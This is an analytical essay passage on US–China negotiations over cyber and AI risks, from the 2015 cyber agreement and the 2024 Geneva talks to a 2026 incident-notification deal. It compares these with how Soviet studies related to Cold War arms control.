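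In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways rivals can end up in conflict. Sometimes each side wants only security but mistakes the other's defenses for preparations to attack, and better information can calm them both. At other times one side wants to change things by force, and better information should make the other side more alarmed. US–China relations involve both. Many American fears about Chinese drones may be exaggerated, but China intends to bring Taiwan under its control and has not ruled out force.

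Hostile governments can still agree about accidents. David Edelman, of the Brookings team, says the team's dialogue with Tsinghua has rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Understanding a rival's hostility would also help negotiators avoid agreements that depend on goodwill, but it would not help them limit a weapon that one side expects to need in a war over Taiwan.

### The 2015 cyber agreement

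In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking that stole trade secrets to help its companies compete. Ordinary spying on governments and armies remained permitted. The two sides also set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline.

The United States already knew a great deal about Chinese hacking. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five PLA officers by name, and China responded by suspending an official working group on cyber issues. In the weeks before the 2015 summit, American newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions, and Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate. The threat of sanctions seems to have done more to bring China to negotiate than any improvement in understanding.

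The dispute over compliance began almost at once. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by Chinese groups, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. American exposure of the hacking and a reorganization of the PLA could both have contributed. In November 2018, during the trade war, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later US prosecutors charged two more hackers, this time linking them to China's civilian intelligence service. The Chinese government called the accusations fabricated.

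Better understanding might have improved the text. The agreement depended on the purpose of a theft, which is hard to prove when the same stolen engine design could help both an air force and an airliner manufacturer. A specialist in China's policy of military-civil fusion could have pointed this out, and a specialist in its security services might have asked whether civilian spies would take over from the PLA. But the American negotiators would then have needed China to accept a stricter rule, and there is little sign that it would have.

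Chinese officials accuse the United States of hacking too. When a reporter asked in March 2026 about an alleged Pentagon plan to have AI search China's power grids for weaknesses, a Chinese spokesperson called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). American officials say that Chinese hackers have already planted malicious software in American power and water systems. Each military would presumably want the ability to disrupt the other's infrastructure in a war, so the accusations may reflect a fairly accurate understanding of each other.

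### Geneva, May 2024

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation to the first official AI talks (White House, 2024). The Commerce Department also took part. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese readout. Officials from China's science and industry ministries, economic planning agency and internet regulator also attended. Neither government listed a defense ministry or armed force among the participants.

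Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. This slightly overstates the contrast, since Chhabra and Center were policy officials and China also sent representatives of its technology agencies. The more important difference was that the American leads, Chhabra and Center, worked on technology, while the Chinese lead, Yang, worked on relations with the United States.

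Before the Geneva AI talks, an American official said that the meeting was for exchanging views on technical risks, that no particular results were expected, and that the US delegation would raise the PLA's growing use of AI, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. The Chinese delegation asked the United States to reverse its technology limits and proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). In their readouts afterwards, the United States complained about China's misuse of AI, and China complained about American restrictions.

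Neither government seems to have explained why no second round followed. The disagreement over the agenda left them little to discuss further, an American election was six months away, and in December the Biden administration tightened the chip controls again. After Trump took office, a tariff war occupied the officials who dealt with China. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation, CNAS reports, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth or follow up.

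Better preparation could have made the Geneva talks more useful. An American who knew the Chinese system would have seen from Yang's position that Beijing intended to talk about the whole relationship, and could have proposed separate sessions for risks and for complaints. But preparation would not have changed China's main demand or persuaded the United States to grant it. The Americans would not trade chips for safety promises, and Singer thinks they were right.

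The Lima statement came six months later, after what CNAS calls "a year of grinding diplomacy". The chip dispute was no closer to a solution by then. The two governments could agree on the statement because neither had to give up anything it wanted, and because diplomats had spent a long time on one sentence.

### The trade channel in 2026

On September 20, 2026, American and Chinese officials met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York for more than nine hours, according to Caixin. Vice Premier He Lifeng brought China's chief trade negotiator and a vice finance minister. Bessent came with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. They discussed tariffs, investment and AI. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. Six days later, both governments announced that the presidents had agreed to one.

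None of these officials is known as a specialist in AI or in the other country's armed forces. They succeeded where the Geneva delegations had failed because their leaders wanted a result for the summit and trusted them to deliver it. That counts against the claim that poor understanding was the main obstacle.

China also accepted keeping chip controls separate from the AI talks, which it had resisted in 2024. Greer said that controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda. Beijing may have accepted this partly because relief from the controls is worth less to it than before. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was building up its own industry, AsiaOne reported. Chinese commentators argue that further controls will only speed up that effort, according to Asia Times (2026). On the Monday before the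 Shenzhen summit, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centers, but Xi still met Trump.

Learning also played a part, though it was mostly about the technology. Singer points out that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. By 2026 Chinese scientists were measuring risks that Chinese officials could still treat as an American preoccupation in 2024.

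The trade officials left for later the details on which specialists would have made the most difference. People who knew both militaries could have defined "incident" to cover a lost patrol boat and asked which Chinese office could reach the PLA at night.

They might also have kept military AI on the agenda. Before the May summit, Chinese analysts expected the presidents to discuss channels for military AI risks, and perhaps to add detail to the Lima statement (Amber Wang, 2026, *Could military AI use be on the agenda*). After the summit, Bessent talked about keeping AI models away from criminals and terrorists. The officials in charge may have chosen that subject because they knew it better, or because the militaries did not want to discuss military AI.

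### Soviet studies and arms control

Supporters of more training in Chinese can point to the Cold War. After 1945 the United States built a field of Soviet studies almost from nothing, and the agreements with Moscow came later.

| Years | Soviet studies in the United States | Arms control |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–48 | Columbia and Harvard open Russian research centers | American plan for international control of atomic energy fails |
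| 1958 | Congress funds language and area studies after the Soviet satellite Sputnik | Talks on a nuclear test ban begin |
| 1963 | Field growing | Hotline and partial test ban |
| 1972 | Funding starting to shrink | SALT agreement and treaty limiting missile defenses |
| 1979–83 | Shortage of new specialists leads Congress to create another program | SALT II never ratified; Soviet negotiators walk out of missile talks |
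| 1987 | Funding partly restored | Treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles |

The United States invested in understanding the Soviet Union mainly to compete with it. The US Air Force paid Harvard to interview Soviet refugees to learn how Soviet society would hold up in a war. The United States later used the same knowledge for arms control.

Some specialists on the Soviet Union clearly helped. Raymond Garthoff studied Soviet military writing at RAND, published a book on Soviet doctrine in 1953, and later served on the American delegation at the SALT talks. During the Cuban missile crisis, Llewellyn Thompson, a diplomat who knew the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev personally, told President Kennedy that Khrushchev might withdraw the missiles if he could claim to have saved Cuba from invasion. Thompson was right, and his understanding of Khrushchev came from years in Moscow rather than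 from a university, which supports sending people to live in the other country.

The history of missile defense comes closest to showing that understanding can change a government's policy. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument that missile defenses would worsen the arms race. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defenses. In between, Soviet scientists discussed the subject with American colleagues at unofficial conferences. But the United States had also started building its own missile defense, which gave Moscow a new reason to want a limit.

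Expertise did not guarantee good judgment. In September 1962 American intelligence agencies, which employed many Soviet specialists, concluded that Moscow was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, even though the missiles were already arriving. Having more experts did not reliably lead to more agreements either. The United States had far more Soviet specialists in 1980 than in 1963, but arms control still broke down after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

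Fear and rough equality seem to have mattered more. The hotline and the test ban followed the Cuban crisis within a year. SALT came after a Soviet build-up had left neither side with a lead worth protecting, and after satellites had become able to count missiles. Neither of the conditions that preceded SALT holds for military AI today, since Trump wants to preserve an American lead and no satellite can inspect a drone's software. A 1971 agreement had also eased the Cold War's most dangerous territorial dispute, over Berlin, whereas Taiwan's status remains unsettled.

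Other disputes did not always prevent a deal. In May 1972 the United States mined the harbors of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Soviet leaders wanted the SALT agreement enough that they still received President Nixon in Moscow two weeks later and signed it.

Soviet officers also took part in those negotiations. They were so secretive that General Nikolai Ogarkov reportedly asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on his own delegation. But American specialists could still question him, and he knew the answers. They have not yet been able to question the PLA about AI in any official meeting made public.
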